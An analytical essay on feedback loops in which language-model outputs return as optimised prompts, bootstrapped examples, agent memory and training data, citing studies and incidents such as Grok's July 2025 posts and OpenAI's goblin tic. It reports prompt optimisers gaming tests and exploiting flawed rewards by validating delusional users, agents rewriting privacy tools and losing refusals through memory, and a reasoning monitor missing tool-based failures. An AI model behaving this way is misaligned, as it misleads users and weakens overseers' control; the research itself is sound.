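Many optimisers treat a language model's critique of an output as a "textual gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. By analogy, the critique should show how to change the prompt.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this analogy by giving the optimiser wrong answers to learn from. If critiques worked like gradients, wrong answers would make the prompt less accurate. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run used ten batches of three questions. They did 30 repeats of every configuration in which each new prompt automatically replaced the old one.

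The wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy. Leaving the answers out reduced accuracy on the liar puzzles, but not significantly on the science questions or the arithmetic. On those two tasks, asking a model to improve the prompt helped even when the model saw no examples.

With 30 repeats, each comparison in these tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss. Other configurations, which checked each new prompt on validation cases before accepting it, had only five repeats and a 12% chance, so their null results are very weak evidence against a large loss.

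Melcer and colleagues suggest that the optimisers mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to keep the answer within the length limit. None of this advice depends on correct labels. In terms of the Price equation, much of the change would then come from transmission, through the tendencies of the model that rewrites the prompt. A team's prompt may therefore keep changing in the same way after the team corrects its faulty labels.

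Optimisers also add specific advice. GEPA's prompt for a question-answering task that requires two searches includes advice to search for the wider region if the first document covers only a small parish. The Terminal-Bench lessons are even more specific. The rewriting model may use details from the feedback when there are plenty and otherwise fall back on its own ideas. *Improving the Improver* (2026) points out that a single overall score, or a loosely worded critique, can justify several different edits, which leaves the rewriter a lot of freedom.

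Prompts chosen by their scores can grow long. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to revise the prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, for gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points on two kinds of test. In *ESPO* (2026), GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, reached 2,845 characters, while the paper's own optimiser achieved comparable accuracy with 1,008.

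One likely reason is that each failure suggests another rule, while keeping an old rule that no longer helps doesn't lower the score. The prompt can then grow steadily even if the scoring doesn't take length into account. But growth isn't inevitable, since Spotify's optimiser produced a short prompt.

### Prompts that game the test

Selection can also favour prompts that satisfy a test in a way its designer didn't intend. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) looked for this in 148 requests from the IFEval benchmark. Each request contains constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, and GPT-4o had failed every request at least once in 20 attempts. Two optimisers rewrote every request over 15 rounds to make GPT-4o follow the constraints more reliably.

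TextGrad, which popularised textual gradients, repeatedly revises a prompt using a language model's critiques. PrefPO, by Singhal and colleagues, generates outputs from two prompts and has a language model choose the better output without seeing either prompt. PrefPO then rewrites the prompt that produced the other output.

| | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO, told to make minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
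| Requests where all 20 outputs passed | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Prompts that an LLM judge flagged for gaming | 85.8% | 37.2% | 31% |
| Average length relative to the original | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |

The flagged changes included replacing "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65", and banning words that the original request allowed.

The judge's absolute rates are unreliable, because it also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had touched. Nobody checked the flags against human judgements of gaming, and the researchers were comparing their own method with a competitor's. Still, the gap of almost 50 points between the optimisers is much larger than this false-alarm rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that PrefPO games less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes have fewer chances to build up.

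Whether "exactly 65" counts as gaming is also debatable. An answer with 65 sentences satisfies a request for at least 50, and aiming high is a sensible precaution for a model that counts badly. Suppose the number of sentences varies around the target with a standard deviation of 6. An output would pass about half the time with a target of 50, and about 95% of the time with a target of 60. But the chance that all 20 outputs pass is only about 40% with a target of 60, compared with about 90% with a target of 65. A stricter test therefore requires a target further above the minimum.

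A user who would have been happy with 52 sentences now gets 65 every time. A one-sided test like this produces a directional shift even when the judge is unbiased, because it deducts points for falling short but not for overshooting. The same thing could happen with any minimum, such as a minimum number of sources in an answer or warnings in medical advice.

Telling the optimiser to change as little as possible reduced the gaming somewhat. The pass rate also fell, though with 148 requests the fall could be chance. If it is real, a loop that chooses prompts by pass rate alone will tend to discard the more faithful ones.

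### When the starting prompt is bad

An optimiser can also make a bad prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own optimiser, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same prompt. VISTA uses separate agents to propose possible causes of failure and to rewrite the prompt, tests several of these causes in parallel, and sometimes restarts from a random point.

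The result is odd because GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool, so it can't return a prompt with a lower average validation score. If the published accuracies come from separate test questions, as is usual, the validation scores must have predicted test accuracy poorly. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a benchmark for optimising systems of several models, keeps the starting prompts unless the optimised ones beat them on GEPA's validation cases. That precaution wouldn't help here because it relies on the same scores.

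A bad starting prompt doesn't usually lead to this outcome, however. *ESPO* started GEPA from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets, and average accuracy rose from 31.12% to 70.91%. An optimiser that only added worked examples finished slightly below the starting point, at 29.65%. The GSM8K result therefore suggests that GEPA can fail badly from some starting prompts. Two teams using the same optimiser, data and model could also end up with very different behaviour because they began with different prompts.

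### Instability at a hospital

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a different kind of failure in a system that revised its own prompts for detecting symptoms in clinical text. The researchers tested it on shortness of breath (present in 23% of cases), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" of long COVID (3%).

*Sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the system detects, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one iteration to the next, with larger swings for rarer symptoms. At one point, the system had 95% accuracy on brain fog but detected no true cases. Accuracy was a poor proxy here because a system that always answers "no" would be right 97% of the time.

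The swings may be partly due to the small number of brain fog cases. A validation set of 200 would contain only about six, so each one would change sensitivity by 17 points. The rewriter could make this worse by reacting only to the latest errors, loosening the definition after missed cases and tightening it again after false alarms. MGH tried adding a second agent to monitor and correct the process, but it overcorrected and the swings grew.

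*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a possible remedy, although nobody seems to have tried it on the hospital's problem. The method gives the rewriter similar cases that the prompt already gets right, so that an edit is less likely to break them. On HotpotQA, one such edit raised accuracy on held-out questions from 51.4% to 60.4%.

MGH's swings are instability rather than a directional shift. But the same account describes the system becoming steadily more conservative until it detected nothing, which would be directional. Both could be true. Averaging sensitivity over many reruns would help to separate them, because swings that fell at different times in different runs would largely cancel.

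An unstable loop can still leave a lasting change, because somebody eventually stops it and deploys the current version. If that version is a bad iteration, the system will go on missing cases. MGH let the process finish and then chose the best iteration. This prevented the worst failures, and on brain fog the system beat an expert-compiled list of search terms by 331%. However, the winner's curse is strongest when choosing among many unstable iterations on a few positive cases, so the chosen iteration needs another test on fresh cases.

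### Reading what the optimiser wrote

Optimising prompts is arguably safer than training weights, even if both use the same flawed score. Any exploit that prompt optimisation produces has to appear in the prompt, usually in plain English, where a developer can find it and delete it. The same exploit is harder to find when training stores it among billions of weights.

Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards support this. In one, simulated users described false or delusional beliefs. Sceptical users had a history of checking advice with professionals, while trusting users had a history of following AI advice without question. The reward was higher for debunking sceptical users' beliefs and for agreeing with trusting users. GEPA's prompt instructed the model to check the user's history, debunk the belief if the user was sceptical, and validate it if the user was trusting. In their written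 reasoning, models trained on the same reward with reinforcement learning only sometimes acknowledged that they didn't share the user's belief, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

The researchers also used a language model to remove the exploits from the optimised prompts, in this setting and two others. The flawed reward generally fell, while performance on the intended goal rose. Removing the exploits left the useful instructions in place. Editing a trained model's weights this selectively would be much harder.

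Some trade-offs are just as easy to spot in ordinary optimised prompts. *What Should the Reflector See?* reproduces one that tells the model to "Prioritize constraint compliance above all else" and to obey a rule such as "No verbs" even if the result is ungrammatical. A reader can see that optimisation sacrificed grammatical output for a higher score.

The argument is weaker for instructions that look harmless. In the experiment with delusional users, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" sometimes survived the clean-up, and it tended to make the model endorse the user's beliefs. "Exactly 65 sentences" also looks like an ordinary request until someone compares it with the original. If the model already exploited a reward before optimisation, describing the exploit in the prompt may not raise the score, so the optimiser may not add it.

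Length makes all of this harder. A developer can study a five-line prompt word by word, but may only skim one of 195 lines, most of which will be sensible advice. Judging the text is also difficult. When 16 researchers and engineers rated the readability, specification and maintainability of prompts for Singhal and colleagues, their agreement was low (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The raters weren't looking for exploits, so this is only indirect evidence about how well people would find them. Comparing each version with the previous one leaves much less text to check, but requires a record of the changes. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners had left 78% of their prompt changes undocumented.

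Prompt optimisation also can't always replace training. In two of the three experiments with flawed rewards, reinforcement learning earned more reward than any optimised prompt. A team that wants the highest score may therefore train the weights anyway, and lose the chance to read what the model has learned.

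## Outputs that return through examples, revisions and memory

Prompt optimisers rewrite instructions, while other systems put the model's own outputs back into its context as examples to imitate, drafts to improve or notes on past tasks. The model's earlier text influences its next output just as text from a person does, so a mistake or habit in one output can carry over into many later ones even though the weights stay the same.

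### Examples that the model writes

Good examples for a prompt take time to write, especially if they include worked reasoning. DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models, can have a model produce them by *bootstrapping*. This technique automates what the user in an earlier example did when she pasted her favourite answers into her prompt.

In DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a "teacher" answers each training question, and a developer-supplied metric checks the answer. If the answer passes, DSPy saves the run as a demonstration and adds it to the program's prompt. By default, the teacher is a copy of the same program that will receive the demonstrations, but the developer can choose a different one, such as a stronger model.

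Before the teacher answers a question, DSPy removes that question from the teacher's examples so that the teacher can't copy the answer. But the basic version doesn't check a demonstration again once it has passed the metric, so a wrong answer that passes goes into the prompt as an example of how to do the task.

Suppose the model gets 80% of the training questions right, and the metric passes every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 right ones and 5 wrong ones pass, so 5 in 85, or about 6%, of the stored examples are wrong. If a is the share of answers that are right and q is the share of wrong answers that pass, then

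wrong share of stored examples = (1 − a)q / (a + (1 − a)q)

DSPy puts up to four bootstrapped demonstrations in a prompt by default. The last column of this table gives the chance that at least one of four demonstrations is wrong, if errors are independent.

| Wrong answers that pass | Wrong examples, model 50% right | Wrong examples, model 80% right | At least one wrong in four, model 80% right |
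|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% | 6% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 38% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 59% |

Even with a metric that catches three-quarters of the errors, more than one prompt in five would contain a wrong example. The problem is worse where the model is weaker, which is where a developer most wants examples to help.

Retries can further increase the share of wrong answers in the store. DSPy makes one attempt at each question by default, but the developer can allow several, and DSPy accepts the first answer that passes. Retries don't change the share of wrong answers if every question is equally hard. But suppose the model always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, and each wrong answer has a fresh 25% chance of passing. With three attempts, 58% of those questions end up with a wrong answer in the store, and the share of wrong answers rises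 from about 6% to 13%.

Many metrics are unreliable, for example because they call a language model. DSPy warns that "a flaky metric corrupts the family", because the demonstrations then depend partly on which answers happened to pass. The default settings already provide one safeguard by filling the remaining places in the prompt, up to a total of 16, with labelled examples from the training set. If 12 of the 16 are labelled examples and all of those are correct, the share of wrong examples falls from 6% to about 1.5%. The labelled examples play the same role as fresh material in the model of the verbal tic.

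Bootstrapping becomes a loop if the developer uses the improved program as the teacher for the next run. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy starts at 80%, the prompt contains only bootstrapped examples, and each percentage point of wrong examples lowers accuracy by one point. If the metric passes a quarter of wrong answers, accuracy levels off near 71%, with about 9% of the examples wrong. If it passes half of them, accuracy drops to 69%, then 62%, then 56%, and keeps falling. Under these assumptions, accuracy levels off only if the metric passes no more than about 44% of wrong answers.

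A wrong example could do much less harm in practice. Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers hardly hurt their prompt optimisers, but those optimisers used the answers to write general advice. In bootstrapping, the prompt shows the model the wrong answer itself as an example to imitate, which seems more likely to do damage.

A metric that checks only the final answer accepts any length, tone or layout, as well as any faulty step that happened to lead to the right answer. All of these go into the prompt with the answer. InferRules, an extension of the method, has a model read the demonstrations and add general rules to the instructions. A pattern shared by four examples could therefore become an explicit rule, though the developer can then read it and delete it.

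### Ten rounds of improving secure code

In a revision loop, the whole output becomes the next input, and often no step checks whether the new version is better. Shukla, Joshi and Syed tested how this affects code in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). They started with ten C and Java programs that handled security-critical jobs, such as storing passwords or checking user permissions. Analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in any of them.

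GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row, with no person intervening between rounds. The experiment had four versions. Every request asked for more features in the first, better performance in the second, and better security in the third, while in the fourth it said only "Please improve this code to make it better." This produced 40 chains of revisions and 400 revised programs. After each round, the researchers looked for flaws with analysis tools and by reading the code.

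Programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The type of request made a large difference.

| Request | Distinct flaws | Critical flaws | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30.4%) |
| Improve performance | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 | Input validation (29.8%) |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |

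The flaws built up in one memory allocation function as GPT-4o repeatedly revised it to make it faster, each time accepting the earlier shortcuts and adding more. It removed the bounds checks in the first round and was reusing memory unsafely by the third. By the seventh, it had written its own memory pool, with several bugs in which the program used memory after releasing it.

Some of the increase was unavoidable, because the programs started with no known flaws and a program with more features has more places for bugs. Shukla and colleagues found that every 10% increase in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws. The averages by round are more informative than the abstract's figure of a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, which is hard to interpret because a percentage rise can't be calculated from a starting count of zero.

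The security requests are the most interesting case because added features can't explain the flaws in the resulting code. GPT-4o replaced standard library calls with its own cryptographic code, added layers of encryption that didn't fit together, and used outdated methods. A likely reason is that every request asked for an improvement, even when the code needed none, and revising sound code can introduce flaws while improving little.

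As in the telephone game, no one chooses among versions, so all the change comes from the model's own revisions. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review between rounds, which would let reviewers reject flawed versions. Having the model grade its own revisions would be a weaker safeguard, since it may overlook flaws it introduced.

GPT-4o is an old model and ten programs are a small sample, so the exact counts probably don't carry over to current models. The difference between requests is more likely to carry over, because a request for speed or features gives the model a reason to remove or bypass a check, and a request for security doesn't.

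### Notes that collapse and notes that overflow

An *agent* is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file system or an email account. Many agents keep notes on what worked and read them before the next task. The model itself usually updates these notes.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes what can happen when a model rewrites all of its notes after every task. The paper reports a test of one such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes.

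Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. One rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, and the agent performed worse with what remained than with no context at all. The next rewrite had only those 122 tokens to work from, so the agent could recover the lost lessons only by learning them again. This single case study shows that a collapse can happen, but not how often.

They also describe a slower problem, *brevity bias*, in which repeated optimisation makes a prompt shorter and more generic. In earlier research on writing software tests, for example, the optimised prompts kept turning into something like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is sensible but leaves out anything specific to the program under test.

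Prompts can shrink this way or grow, as the optimised prompts that went from 5 lines to 195 did. A model tends to add a rule when it has just seen a failure, and to summarise when it has to rewrite a very long text. A team can't assume that its prompt will grow or shrink, but it can easily record the length after every round, and a sudden drop is a useful warning.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, ACE, stores the notes as separate items and never rewrites them as a whole. Each item holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled. In one call, the model does the task and marks which items were useful. In a second it works out the lessons, and in a third it turns them into a few new items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so no single step can erase everything. A separate step removes near-duplicates. On average, ACE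 beat the methods it was compared with by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

However, a list that only grows can fail in the opposite way. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) tested ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 on long streams of tasks. On the StreamBench benchmark, ACE's notes grew to more than 130,000 tokens, and the average reward fell to 0.17, compared with 0.60 for the same model without notes. On the TRACE benchmark, the notes exceeded the model's limit of 200,000 tokens, and the reward fell from 0.64 to 0.05. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, ACE did slightly better than no notes (0.370 against 0.352).

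Goel and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and ACE's removal of duplicates should have limited the growth, so different settings might have avoided the worst of this. But exceeding the context limit is a failure regardless of how anyone judges quality. Goel and colleagues' system, RIZZ, keeps separate notes for different kinds of task and drops the least important material when the prompt gets too long. It scored 0.63 on StreamBench and 0.71 on TRACE.

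RIZZ also adds an answer to its examples only after a program scores it highly enough. In these tests the program could compare answers with known correct ones, which most deployed agents can't do. Without known answers, the score is another imperfect metric, and RIZZ would add wrong answers at the rates calculated above for bootstrapped examples.

### When the notes teach the wrong lesson

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed in several ways that notes can make an agent behave worse even when they are complete, accurate and of manageable length.

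A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B first collected strategies while it fixed bugs in ordinary software over three rounds. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code on the RedCode-Gen benchmark. With the strategies in its context and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

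Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. A simpler possible explanation is that, after reading a long block of programming advice, a model treats the next request as another programming job. Giving the agent equally long advice from a human programmer would help distinguish these explanations. If refusals fell just as much, the agent's own experience would not be the main cause.

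In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained records of earlier actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. Feedback in the records favoured a shortcut that was wrong for the new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, took the unsafe shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the seven models tested took it in any case.

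This is strong evidence that misleading records can steer a capable model. It doesn't show how often an agent would build up such records by itself, because the researchers wrote these by hand.

One study simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, that stored its own interactions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings.

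The test used only ten requests, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and it covered only one model in one scenario. The explanation also comes from reading the logs. Deleting that one record and rerunning the later rounds would test it directly.

If the explanation is right, memory can change behaviour far more abruptly than the slight preference that spread the verbal tic. A record in memory can influence every later request that retrieves it, so a single lucky rating is enough to cause such a change.

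Shao and colleagues also tried telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently, which helped only partly.

| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful requests for malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe shortcuts in the 40 cases, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

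The reminder restored 12.5 of the 45 points lost in refusals, or a little over a quarter, and removed a similar fraction of the unsafe shortcuts. An instruction to ignore bad lessons can't have much effect if the model doesn't recognise which ones are bad.

### Comparing agents with and without updates

A newer benchmark, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026), tests whether ordinary feedback leads agents to make harmful changes to themselves. The agent is a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It first does five everyday tasks, receives feedback, and may update its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then prevent further updates and give it five more tasks. All of these can be done safely, but the agent's new habits might cause harm, for example by revealing private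 information to someone who doesn't need it. A copy that never updated itself does the same tasks.

The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Those that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies had no safety failures.

The zero results from the method, because a program searched for tasks that the updated agent would fail and the copy would pass, and revised the tasks to produce that outcome. Das and colleagues therefore also counted failures on every version of the tasks that the program tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the copies failed 833 (24%).

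That is a much smaller difference, and it may still be too large, because the search was designed to make the updated agents fail. In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, but in 242 cases only the copy did, so an update sometimes went with safer behaviour. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the outputs, including its own. The benchmark supports the claim that self-updates made these agents more useful and somewhat less safe on tasks designed to expose the problem.

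It also suggests that changes to tools are the riskiest updates. In the 720 selected tests, agents failed 56% of the time after changing their tools, compared with 39% after changing their instructions and 37% after changing their memory. One agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request. Memory updates often went wrong by leaving out the circumstances in which a fact or rule applied. Instruction updates tended to go wrong through words like "always", which turned a preference for one task into a policy for all of them.

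Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks suspicious outputs. In a test with Kimi K2.5, it blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs and 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, where the flaw is in the tool's code and the reasoning can look normal.

### Grok in July 2025

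Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies there, and xAI later published an explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

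To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which matter. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

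According to xAI, this made Grok give priority to earlier posts in a thread and reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in it, including hate speech. Grok's replies became part of the thread, so it may also have been following its own earlier posts, although xAI mentions only the leanings that users triggered. The company removed the old code and rewrote the system around it.

This is the company's own account of an embarrassing failure, and it does not include the ablation results. It is still plausible, because a model that follows an instruction to match a thread's tone will write vile replies when the thread is vile.

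During the episode, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which became a meme. In a later statement that Willison quotes, xAI explained that when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and came across the meme. The model's earlier output had returned through a search engine, with no faulty instruction to prompt it. xAI changed the system prompt again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new version instructed Grok not to base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

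### Why clearing the context may not help

In an ordinary chat with no memory feature, any drift in the model's behaviour ends with the conversation. The weights haven't changed, so a new chat with an empty context should restore the original behaviour.

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove an error when the application fills the new context from a store. DSPy saves the demonstrations as part of the program, so every call begins with them, including any wrong ones. An agent with a memory file reads it again at the start of the next session. Agents that share a playbook can pass a bad lesson to people who never saw the conversation it came from and can't remove it by clearing their own chats. Grok's meme was on the public web, where xAI couldn't delete it.

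Deleting the whole store also discards the useful lessons, so it is better to delete only the bad entry, if the developer can find it. ACE's separate items make this easier, while a summary that the model has rewritten many times may have no single entry to delete. Even after the bad entry is gone, later entries may repeat its lesson. If InferRules has already turned a faulty demonstration into a rule, deleting the demonstration leaves the rule in place.

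Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change that an agent makes to itself, testing each change before it goes live, and keeping earlier versions that are known to be safe. The developers of the agent that learned to give refunds tested it every ten rounds, so they could have gone back to round 50 and lost only ten rounds of experience. Going back removes the record that earned a high rating, but if customers keep giving top ratings for refunds they shouldn't have received, the agent will probably learn to give them again.

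## Outputs that return as training data

Deleting a bad example from a prompt or an agent's memory no longer helps once a developer has trained the model on it. Developers often train on model outputs anyway, because outputs cost little to generate and they can select the ones they like.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* is the deliberate version of this step. A developer writes a prompt that produces the behaviour she wants, collects the model's outputs, and trains the model to behave the same way without the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the technique because a long prompt uses up part of the limited text a model can read at once. Its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a well-behaved assistant, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). Later researchers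 distilled task instructions, worked examples and descriptions of a persona.

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the quantity that training minimises in a form equivalent to this:

L = E_x [ D_KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p′(y | x) ) ]

Here t is the prompt, x is a user's request and y is an output. The original model, p, receives the prompt, but the model in training, p′, doesn't. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. E_x is the average over requests.

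Suppose a playful prompt makes a model open 30% of its replies with a joke, compared with 5% without the prompt. The loss can reach zero only if the new model opens 30% of its replies with a joke without the prompt. The same applies to everything else the prompt changes, including effects the developer never noticed.

In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher that writes the outputs and the student that learns from them start out as the same model, but only the teacher sees the full prompt. Training therefore transfers only the effect of the prompt. A developer can do this by accident if she saves outputs that a model wrote under one prompt and later trains on them under another.

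### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal tic spread through several versions of GPT-5. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's outputs for tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

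GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more often. OpenAI then noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing it added a system prompt that told the model to be a nerdy, playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. The part OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the rate under Nerdy was about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

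(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt explained some of this, but not why mentions grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at its reinforcement learning. One of the scores in that training rewarded outputs that suited the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared rollouts (outputs produced during training) that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

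The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not of responses, and it doesn't measure how often the model mentioned goblins or how much extra reward they earned. The right baseline is about 50%, since a reward unaffected by creatures would still favour them in roughly half the datasets by chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. If the datasets were independent, a reward unaffected by creatures would favour them in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time.

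OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It then tracked mentions over the course of training, both with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the rate under Nerdy had doubled from 2% to 4%, a rate 78 times lower would have doubled from about 0.026% to 0.051%. (OpenAI doesn't publish the actual rates.)

OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop:

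1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic.
3. The tic appears more often in new rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses model-written rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

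As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, to suppress a habit that remained in the model's weights. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of these creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

### The reward or the reused outputs?

The evidence that the reward contributed is good, because OpenAI measured both the reward's preference for creature words and the matching rise in their use without the Nerdy prompt. The evidence for the fine-tuning step is weaker. OpenAI found creature words in the data, but it doesn't report an experiment that trained two copies of a model, one on the full data and one on the same data without the creature outputs, and compared how often each mentioned goblins.

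The evidence from GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether reused outputs contributed to the rise. OpenAI began training the model before finding the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have acted on it directly, even though users never got the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5. In that case, the reward could explain the rise without reused outputs. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data without reporting the separate effect of each fix.

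The drop in March doesn't settle the question either. If the rate of mentions in responses that had used the Nerdy prompt fell to the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by about 66% with no change to the weights.

Still, the fine-tuning step is plausible. If OpenAI removed the Nerdy prompt from the Nerdy personality's rollouts before training on them, it was distilling that personality into the default model, including its references to goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the prompt.

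### Why a trait leaks from one prompt to another

A model uses the same weights whatever its prompt. Training under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that also help produce answers without that prompt, so it is unsurprising that some of the trained behaviour appears in those answers too. How much carries over depends on the prompt and on the model's earlier training.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this by imitating the goblin problem on a small scale. They told the model Qwen3-4B to act as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions goblins, and kept the answers that mentioned them. They then fine-tuned models on these answers under various system prompts and tested each model under other prompts. They did the same for three other behaviours. Across the four behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models, they fine-tuned 120 models.

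When Qwen3-4B was trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When it was trained under persona prompts instead, it mentioned them in an average of 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a shared *default persona*, the way a model behaves when it has no special instructions. A bland training prompt keeps the model close to its default state, so training changes that default and the trait appears everywhere. A distinctive persona puts the model in a different state, and the trait stays confined to that state. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default values before any fine-tuning. The trait tended to leak less when the prompt had moved the activations further,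 with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

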